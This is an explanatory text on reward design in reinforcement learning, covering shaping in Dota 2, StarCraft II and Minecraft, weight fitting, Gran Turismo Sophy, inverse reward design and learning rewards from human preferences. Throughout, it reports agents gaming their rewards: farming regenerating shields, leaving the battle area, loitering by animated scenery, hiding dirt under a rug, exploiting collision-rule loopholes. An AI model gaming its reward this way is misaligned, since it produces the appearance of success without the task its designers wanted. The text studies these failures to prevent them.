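Only some of the reward terms resemble a potential. A hero loses reward as its health falls and regains it as its health recovers, so getting hurt and healing again earns roughly zero net reward. But a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing it. If it could gain and lose the same gold repeatedly, it could keep collecting reward without making progress, as in the bay in the practice race.

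A barracks is worth more than a win in this table, but Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Thirty minutes into a game, a barracks is worth 1.3 and a win is still worth 5. Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on and earn more reward, so without this correction, training concentrated on the later stages and neglected the opening. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that both teams could never gain from the same event.

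The team also had to decide how much of a reward the heroes should share. If hero i earns ρᵢ (rho) and the average for the team is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ (tau) is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers call *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0 the first hero keeps the whole point, at τ = 0.5 it receives 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The designers wanted τ = 1, because only the team can win. But a hero that receives a fifth of everyone's rewards has trouble telling which ones it caused. In tests, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the very start, and values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The designers could therefore begin with rewards that are easy to learn from and move towards the reward they wanted.

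The designers added the penalty for being in the wrong lane because the agents had started moving as a group of five down one of the map's three main routes, or lanes. This won fights but gave up the resources in the other two. They assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving. A later comparison with and without the assignments found little benefit, so the penalty may have been unnecessary.

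Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone, with the horizon extended to an hour. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. It learned much more slowly than the shaped agent and seemed weaker in the opening, where the result is furthest away. Shaping made learning faster but was not essential to reach a moderate level. The experiment doesn't show whether wins and losses alone could have produced a champion, because nobody ran it at full scale.

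The shaped reward also did not reflect at least one improvement. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the model's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 percent of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, and the researchers think this is why training never made the change. Agents that are already very good at earning intermediate rewards may have little more to gain from those rewards, even when they could still win more often.

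### StarCraft II

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from wins and losses and from rewards for following openings that human players had used. DeepMind thus took the intermediate steps from human games, whereas OpenAI's team had written its own for Dota 2.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge uses the same game for small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. According to *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024), the agents share a reward for the damage they inflict, with 10 extra points for each enemy killed and 200 for killing them all. The benchmark scales these rewards so that the maximum total is around 20.

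Some enemy units have shields that recover when nobody attacks them. In an account included by Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, says the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing off the units. The shields work like the returning targets in the practice race. The 200 points for victory could not prevent the delay, because the agents would receive them once, no matter when they won.

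The designers patched the exploit, but *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of the benchmark, warns that totals in the original may exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. It seems that agents could still earn reward for damaging the same shield twice. A potential-based solution would be to set Φ to the negative of the enemies' remaining health and shields. Each recovered shield point would then reduce the agents' reward by as much as they could earn by removing it again.

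Removing the shaping did not stop agents from exploiting the benchmark either. In experiments without it, rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but the agents had learned to run outside the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought well. The designers fixed this by changing how the environment handled its boundary.

### Minecraft

Researchers have often given agents the task of obtaining a diamond in Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron for an even better one, and then find a diamond deep underground. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a competition called MineRL in which an agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each item in this sequence, and later items were worth exponentially more.

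*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the learning algorithm DreamerV3, kept the 12 milestones but made each worth 1 point, once per attempt, so that the return shows how far the agent got. The agent also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered, although the researchers did not test whether this helped. They found that the original environment ended the attempt when the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond. As a result, many successful attempts did not receive the final reward.

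Rewarding each milestone only once prevents an agent from collecting the same item forever, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In the practice race, suppose each target gives its 10 points only once. The first lap of the bay then earns 30 points and later laps earn nothing. Doing one lap and then the course returns 160, while racing straight to the finish returns 130. The best plan now finishes ten steps late instead of never finishing, which may be good enough.

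A once-only reward also gives an agent no direct reason to collect the second and third logs it needs for later items. DreamerV3's agent had to learn to collect them from the rewards for the milestones that followed. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* instead rewarded every needed item until the agent had the required number. This gives more guidance and still caps the reward, but the designer has to know the quantities in advance.

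Milestones can also be too far apart. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that first learned from videos of people playing and then trained on rewards for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and an agent earns no milestone rewards during that search. Even after learning from the videos, the agent made about 1.4 million attempts in this second stage.

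The same work found that rewarding one milestone can make the next harder to reach. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table to make the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to spend a few seconds picking the table up first. This better plan earns more reward in total, because completing the whole sequence earns more than getting the stone alone, but the agent finds the worse plan first and has to unlearn it.

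### Rewards for novelty

When designers can't list the steps to success, they can reward the agent for encountering anything new. This approach suits Pokemon Red, where an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats its first major opponent. Without this reward, the agent earns nothing at the time for leaving town for the forest.

Dharna and colleagues describe how a developer, Whidden, tried to encourage an agent to explore. The program kept small copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon left the starting room, but then stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept producing new screens, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town. Whidden then required a bigger difference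 before giving a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, after an agent that gets stuck watching a television showing random static. Whidden fixed it easily because the cause was visible on the screen. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a description of the scene instead of its pixels would not be distracted by moving petals, but might find another source of endless novelty in the descriptions.

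Ng and colleagues' original theorem doesn't cover novelty rewards, because these rewards depend on both the agent's current state and what it has already seen. Later researchers extended the theorem to potentials that change over time and to attempts of limited length. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* builds on this work to convert novelty rewards into a potential-based form. The potential is 0 at the last step of each attempt, so the agent can't raise its total by staying with the flowers. It could still waste time there early in training, just as the agent in the grid kept stepping into lava.

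*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another method, which gradually shrinks the added reward until only the original one remains at the end of training. This removes any lasting incentive to watch the flowers, but the designer has to judge how quickly to shrink the added reward. If the novelty reward fades before the agent has won its first major battle, the agent is left with only the sparse reward, which it could not learn from on its own.

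## Choosing reward terms and weights for a task without a score

A taxi ride has no score. The passenger wants to arrive soon, unhurt and without spending too much, but nobody has fixed how many dollars a minute is worth. Anyone training an agent to drive the taxi has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each measurement. It helps to know first whether a reward function can express the task at all.

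### What a reward can express

A standard reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no such reward. In one, an agent on a grid may choose any of four directions but must then keep moving that way. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

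The reason is easier to see in a smaller task. Suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room, and in each room it presses button 1 or button 2. The designer wants it to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which goes where. Let L₁ and L₂ be the total reward from always pressing button 1 or button 2 in the left room, and R₁ and R₂ the same for the right room. The acceptable policies return L₁ + R₂ and L₂ + R₁. Suppose both have the highest possible return, V. The two unacceptable policies then have a combined return of

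(L₁ + R₁) + (L₂ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (L₂ + R₁) = 2V.

Neither unacceptable policy can return more than V, so each must return exactly V. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

The designer can get around this by rewarding only one of the acceptable policies, such as button 1 on the left and button 2 on the right. The designer can also add the last button pressed to the state and reward the agent for changing buttons. But as Abel and colleagues point out, rewards that depend on a long history are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

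For a small environment whose workings are fully known, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will run may therefore not be able to write a correct reward.

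In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied tasks with several goals, each with its own reward, and showed that a single reward can combine these goals only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it therefore can't express "drive as fast as possible while keeping the risk of a collision below a limit." They also showed that a Markov reward generally can't express aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

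Skalse and Abate use a strict standard, which requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward nearly always exists. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters too.

### From objectives to measurements

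Shi and Knox nevertheless use a weighted sum because it is easy to interpret and fit. They first list everything people want from the task and ask why each item matters until they reach the most basic objectives. They then look for something measurable to represent each one. For their example of driving, the procedure gives the following result.

| Initial objective | Fundamental objective | Measurement |
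|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Minimize time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Minimize cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Minimize collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimize passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

It helps to ask why each initial objective matters, because it is often only a means to an end. For example, an agent rewarded for avoiding traffic might take an empty road that adds half an hour to the trip, while an agent rewarded for a short trip would sit through a five-minute jam.

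If an objective has no measurable stand-in, Shi and Knox suggest splitting it into more concrete parts. If a measurement isn't available during training, the designer can use one of its causes instead. If an agent could game a measurement, they recommend adding others, so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

Peak acceleration shows how much judgment this step still requires. It is high in a violent crash, but also in the emergency braking that prevents one, and it may barely change when a car rolls slowly into a cyclist. It also isn't a sum over time steps. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises finding a per-step version of each measurement that sums to its value for the whole trajectory. For trip duration, this is simply −1 per second. For peak acceleration, the designer would have to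 store the highest value so far in the state and penalize the agent only when it exceeds that value.

### Dropping redundant measurements

Some items on the list usually overlap. A sudden jolt raises peak acceleration and also lowers passenger satisfaction, so a reward with both terms counts the jolt twice. Shi and Knox have the designer draw a graph showing which measurements affect others, and assign each measurement a cost, such as the expense of collecting it. A measurement is *covered* if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about.

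Suppose satisfaction depends only on trip duration and peak acceleration. If each of these costs 1 to measure and a passenger survey costs 10, the algorithm selects duration and acceleration and drops the survey.

The rule can also discard too much. Suppose the graph shows speed as the only cause of both trip duration and collisions, and all three are equally easy to measure. Speed covers the other two, so the algorithm keeps only speed. But a weight on speed can only make faster driving always better or always worse, and the designer wanted a trip that was both quick and safe. Replacing outcomes with their causes also rewards how the agent does a task instead of what it achieves, which Sutton and Barto warned against.

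### Fitting the weights

To set the weights, Shi and Knox ask a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Suppose the reward for a trip is

−(minutes) − w × (dollars),

where w is the number of minutes that a dollar is worth, and the designer is sure that w lies between 0 and 4. The designer asks whether the person would prefer a 30-minute trip for $10 or a 40-minute trip for $5. The returns are −30 − 10w and −40 − 5w, which are equal when w = 2. A person who chooses the faster trip therefore values a dollar at less than 2 minutes, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 2. The next question could compare 30 minutes for $10 with 35 minutes for $5, which are equally good at w = 1. Ten such questions narrow the range to about 0.004 minutes per dollar.

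Each additional term adds a dimension to the space of possible weights. Each answer rules out part of that space, and the method picks questions that cut near the centre of what remains. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. Because the outcomes are invented, the designer can ask the exact question needed and round the numbers to make the outcomes easier to compare.

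Shi and Knox emphasize that the answers can never contradict each other, because each question divides only the weights that are still possible. But this also means that a mistaken answer goes undetected. Suppose the person's true value is 1.5 but they choose the slower trip by mistake. The range becomes 2 to 4, and later correct answers move the estimate towards 2. Occasionally repeating a question would help to catch such errors, but would make the process somewhat less efficient.

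The method also assumes that preferences follow a weighted sum and that the designer knows the causal relationships. Shi and Knox prove how many questions it needs but report no experiments with people or trained agents, so nobody yet knows whether it produces better rewards than an experienced designer would. Knox's lecture describes an earlier version of the procedure that ends with an evaluation and allows the designer to return to any previous step. Because so much can go wrong during the procedure, anyone using the newer version should keep that final step.

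### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony's AI division trained a program called Gran Turismo Sophy to race against expert players in the video game Gran Turismo Sport. A race has a winner, but drivers also have to respect a code of sportsmanship that no formula defines. Human judges, called stewards, review collisions and decide who deserves a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on the context.

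*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum of eight terms.

| Term | How the agent earns or loses reward |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Gains reward for distance along the track, except when off course |
| Off-course penalty | Loses reward for time off course, multiplied by speed squared |
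| Wall penalty | Loses reward for time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Loses reward when the tyres slip sideways |
| Passing bonus | Gains reward for gaining ground on a nearby car, loses it for losing ground |
| Any-collision penalty | Loses reward for any contact with another car |
| Rear-end penalty | Loses reward for hitting a car from behind, in proportion to the squared difference in speed |
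| Unsporting-collision penalty | Loses reward for contact that the agent probably caused |

The terms varied slightly by track. On Sarthe, the fastest track, the designers dropped the tyre-slip penalty, made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead of speed squared, and added the unsporting-collision penalty, which they used on no other track.

None of the terms rewards finishing first. The progress reward was meant to encourage fast driving, but against a fast opponent the agent learned to follow behind and collect that reward without risking a crash. The passing bonus fixed this. The agent loses as much for falling back as it gains for catching up, so, unlike the boat circling the bay, it can't gain much by letting a rival past and overtaking again.

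The reward for etiquette took more attempts to design. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the designers began by penalizing every collision, whoever caused it. The agent became timid and braked when other cars came near. To demonstrate the effect, they trained another agent with a very large penalty. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

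They next tried to penalize only collisions that were the agent's fault. They considered training a model to assign blame but had too few labelled examples. They then wrote rules based on conversations with stewards, but every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. About a week before the first public race, in July 2021, agents trained this way shoved opponents aside in an internal test. Expert players told the team that stewards would disqualify the agents.

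The final reward combined a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, with larger penalties for clear misconduct. The agent's earlier timidity did not return because, according to Sony AI, the agent had become better at driving near other cars since the first tests and trained against a better set of opponents. The penalties overlap on purpose, so hitting a car from behind at Sarthe incurs all three. A designer following Shi and Knox might have removed this redundancy.

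Sophy's team lost the July event by 86 points to 70 and received two collision penalties, while the human team received one. It won the October rematch by 104 to 52, after the designers had also enlarged the network and improved the training. The stewards found Sophy's driving acceptable, but at Sarthe they again gave it two penalties for contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties from the reward, the agents became noticeably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

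Etiquette also depended on the training opponents. Sony AI trained agents with the same reward against different opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced against Sophy, while those that trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. A designer who sees poor etiquette should therefore check the training opponents before changing the weights.

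### Designing by trial and error

Sophy's designers wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched it drive and revised the reward. Most reward designers work this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

To see how well this works, they gave 30 people a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning in depth. In the task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward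 values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The correct reward, 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, was available to participants from the start, and every algorithm they could choose was able to learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. When food and water were in opposite corners, 53 percent submitted a reward that failed, compared with 17 percent when food and water were in adjacent corners.

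| State | Correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Under the participant's values, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 on most steps, even though the values seem to rank the states sensibly by how pleasant each one is. When the food is nine steps away, an agent has only a 0.9⁹ = 39 percent chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again, and once thirsty it loses a point at every step until it drinks. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants rated states one at a time like this, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

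Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward each person had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward scored 138,092 and the final one scored 1,031.

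A larger experiment by the same researchers suggests that this is hard to avoid. They tested 5,196 rewards with a single algorithm and changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two discount factors had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. When one algorithm outperforms another, the reward may therefore just suit that algorithm better, which is a problem for any study that compares algorithms using a reward tuned on one of them.

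Trial and error can still help designers, despite these results. Sophy's designers found the loopholes in their blame rules by watching trained agents, and they probably couldn't have found them all by reasoning alone. Half of the participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study named a specific mistake before changing their reward, so they were learning from their attempts. But participants tried only about four rewards each, and the food and water moved every time they trained a new agent, so many may never have seen their final reward tested in the hardest layout. More systematic testing might have caught many of the failures.

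Fitting a reward to an algorithm can be useful when the only aim is to train one good agent, but it becomes harmful when the designer mistakes the fitted reward for a definition of the task. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox advises keeping shaping in a separate function and plotting both returns during training to see if one rises while the other falls. Checks that don't require training, such as the trajectory alignment coefficient and a list of eight sanity checks, can catch other mistakes earlier.

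The study covers one tiny task with a known correct answer, and an hour is much less time than most projects allow. For a task like driving, nobody has a correct reward to compare against, so mistakes may be more common and harder to notice.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer who suspects that a reward is incomplete can have the agent treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. A reward that works in those situations says little about any others. They assume that

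P(proxy | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β × expected true return),

where the expected true return is what the agent would earn, by the true reward, if it followed the proxy in the training world. In other words, designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the situations they considered. A higher β means that the agent assumes a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy that the designer wrote.

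In their example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The training world contains no lava, and the designer forgets to mention it. Suppose the robot later must choose between a 5-step route across one square of lava and a 9-step detour, and each step costs 1. If the proxy gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that takes the proxy literally will cross the lava, because that route scores −5 and the detour scores −9.

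A weight of −10 on lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour in training, so the proxy reward is no evidence for a weight of 0 over −10. A robot using inverse reward design accounts for this by planning for the worst case, in which the short route returns −15 and the detour still returns −9, so it takes the detour.

The same reasoning can prevent some reward hacking. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, but the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. The method also reduced contact with lava when the robot had raw numerical readings and no label for lava, but it did worse when the designer first sorted those readings into the three known types of terrain.

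This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as dangerous ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead. They used simulated designers in their experiments, and because their method requires solving many planning problems, they tested it only on small grids.

The Hungry-Thirsty study supports their main assumption, since far more rewards worked in the easy layout than in the hard one. But designers in the study tended to rate states one at a time, which makes their errors systematic, while the formula treats them as random. If a proxy fails in the training world, as 17 percent did even in the easy layout, the agent may draw the wrong conclusions from it.

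### Keeping requirements out of the sum

When designers know about a danger, a constraint may express it better than a penalty. Suppose the practice race uses the maze rule, −1 per step, and the course now has rocks. The designers want the fastest route that hits a rock in at most 1 percent of attempts. They try a penalty of 1,000 per collision, which lowers a route's average total reward by 10 for each percentage point of collision risk.

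| Route | Steps | Risk in calm water | Cost in calm water | Risk in rough water | Cost in rough water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100 | 5% | 150 | 10% | 200 |
| Wide | 110 | 1% | 120 | 2% | 130 |
| Around the rocks | 150 | 0% | 150 | 0% | 150 |

With the penalty, the agent takes the wide route in calm water, as the designers intended, but it also takes that route in rough water, when the risk is twice the limit. With a constraint, it would switch to the route around the rocks. A larger penalty could fix this case, but the designers would have to find a new value whenever conditions changed. This is a practical consequence of Skalse and Abate's result that a weighted sum can't generally express a limit.

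Algorithms for constrained problems keep the requirement separate from the reward. A common approach raises the penalty weight during training while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below the limit. The designer chooses the limit, which is often easier to justify than a weight, and the algorithm finds the weight.

The cleaning robot that Osei trained to stop hiding dirt under a rug shows both the promise of this idea and how little evidence there is for it so far. Each piece of dirt that the robot covers, or is still carrying when time runs out, adds 1 to a cost. The sensor gives 1 point for every piece that leaves the floor or disappears under a rug, and the true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. Therefore

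sensor points = deliveries + cost.

If a hard rule kept the cost at or below K, the robot's number of deliveries would have to be at least its sensor points minus K. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy the rule, so the sensor reward is still needed to train it to work.

Osei tested a fixed penalty of 2 inside the reward, not a hard rule, so covering dirt gained 1 point and lost 2. The trained robot delivered two pieces to the bin but picked up a third and never took it there, so the penalty did not eliminate every fault it applied to.

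Along with adding the penalty, Osei drew half of each training batch from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the original. Osei did not try the demonstrations without the penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from each. The experiment also covered only one room layout.

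A constraint also protects only against faults that the designer can name and measure. Osei could list every way to hide dirt because the room had only 25 squares and the robot had only six actions. In a real kitchen, a robot might push the dirt under the fridge, where neither the sensor nor the constraint would register it.

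## Learning the reward from human judgments

The usual reason to learn a reward instead of writing one is that people can recognize good behaviour in a task but can't define it. For example, a person watching a kitchen robot push dirt under the fridge would see at once that it wasn't cleaning, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it. The designer collects such judgments and uses them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good people would judge a behaviour to be. The agent then trains on these predictions.

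OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares a reward written by researchers with one learned from human judgments, using each to teach a simulated one-legged robot to backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing their reward, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and two other measurements. The robot trained with it learned to flip, but much less elegantly than the one whose reward was learned from about 900 human choices between short video clips. Those choices took less than an hour of a person's time.

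*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) bases its case for learned rewards on two assumptions: that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, agents can be trained to do tasks that people can't do themselves. People also don't have to know which actions led to a good result, because the training algorithm works that out.

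Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception to the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one, since someone who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe can't judge the answer "yes" either. They argue that asking for an explanation restores this advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. This only helps if the person can spot a bad explanation, because otherwise the agent earns its reward for sounding convincing.

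### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method used to train the backflip in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare clips because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when giving numerical scores.

The agent starts by acting at random. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's attempts and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network fits a reward to the choices collected so far, the agent trains on that reward, and the next clips come from its new behaviour. These steps run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the agent learns.

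To fit the reward, the method needs a link between rewards and choices. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which resembles the rating system used in chess, gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Only the difference between the two sums matters. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A is ahead by 1 it is 0.73, and if A is ahead by 3 it is 0.95. The network's training then minimizes a *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted the actual choices. For each pair, the loss is

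−[μ_A ln P(A over B) + μ_B ln P(B over A)],

where μ_A is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie, and μ_B is 1 − μ_A.

Suppose clip A shows the boat from the practice race making progress along the course, and clip B shows it circling the bay. An early version of the model predicts a total reward of 1 for A and 2 for B, which gives A a 0.27 probability of being chosen. The person chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the network to raise A's total and lower B's. If the totals become 2 and 1, the probability of the person's choice rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to each total is proportional in size to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so choices the model considered unlikely affect it most.

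People occasionally click on the wrong clip, however obvious the difference. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random and replace P with 0.9P + 0.05. If someone mistakenly picks a clip to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, this change reduces the loss from 9.2 to 3.0, so a few mistakes distort the reward less.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because it changes both totals equally. In the practice race, adding 2 to the maze rule's −1 per step gives +1. This new reward fits those comparisons just as well, but it makes twenty laps worth 200 and racing straight only 100. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing attempts of varying length, although their reason was that the way an attempt ends can reveal information about the task.

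Their main results with human answers were as follows.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most games, but often below training on the score |
| Backflip | 900 | Flips repeatedly and lands upright |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
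| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the time |

In the racing game Enduro, where the usual aim is to overtake other cars, people rewarded any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained on the game's own score with the same algorithm. But in Qbert, the agent trained on human judgments never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

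The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. The researchers gave the feedback for the last three tasks in the table themselves, so those results may not hold for judges who understand the method less well.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

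### Learning from demonstrations

People can also demonstrate a task, and *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that explains their behaviour. This suits tasks like driving, which many people do well but few could define.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, these always include a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

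Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. But suppose a person steers the practice boat straight to a finish in the east. Both the maze rule and a reward for heading east would explain this. On a course that runs north, an agent trained with the eastward reward would end up on the wrong shore. A demonstration on that course would rule out the eastward reward. More generally, Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments reduce the ambiguity.

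An algorithm also has to assume something about how people act. One common assumption is that they choose better actions more often:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q),

where Q is the total reward that would follow from taking the action and then acting as well as possible, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. People's mistakes then become informative. If someone often takes a slightly slow route but almost never hits a rock, the algorithm can infer that hitting a rock is much worse than losing time. If this assumption is exactly right and the algorithm knows the person's policy, the reward it infers ranks every policy correctly.

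The assumed model of human behaviour is never exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that most algorithms assume people discount future rewards by a constant factor and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found that people often violate both assumptions. More realistic models can reduce the error, but Skalse and Abate don't expect any model to eliminate it.

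*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the algorithm assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, or is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment, the inferred reward may be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. A wrong value of β, however, does not harm the ranking of policies.

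Potential-based shaping helps to explain the problem with discounting. Shaping rewards cancel only when future rewards are discounted by the same factor used in the shaping formula. For a state with a potential of 1,000, the shaping reward for staying there is −20 per step at γ = 0.98 and −10 at γ = 0.99. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 may infer a reward containing a shaping term that is harmless at 0.99. If the person's discount factor is 0.98, that term differs by 10 per step from the one that would cancel, and this difference could be larger than anything in the true reward.

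These are worst-case results, since a single badly inferred reward is enough to break the guarantee. The rewards behind ordinary tasks may not contain such large hidden terms. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards an algorithm considers might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. They also recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other evidence.

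### Combining the two on Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with preference comparisons on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent first imitated an expert's play, then trained with a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons, so the researchers could separate errors in the method from human errors.

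With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. It surpassed human performance in Pong and Enduro, which imitation can't do. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and hard to find, agents made no progress on comparisons alone, because people have nothing useful to compare when an agent never finds anything good.

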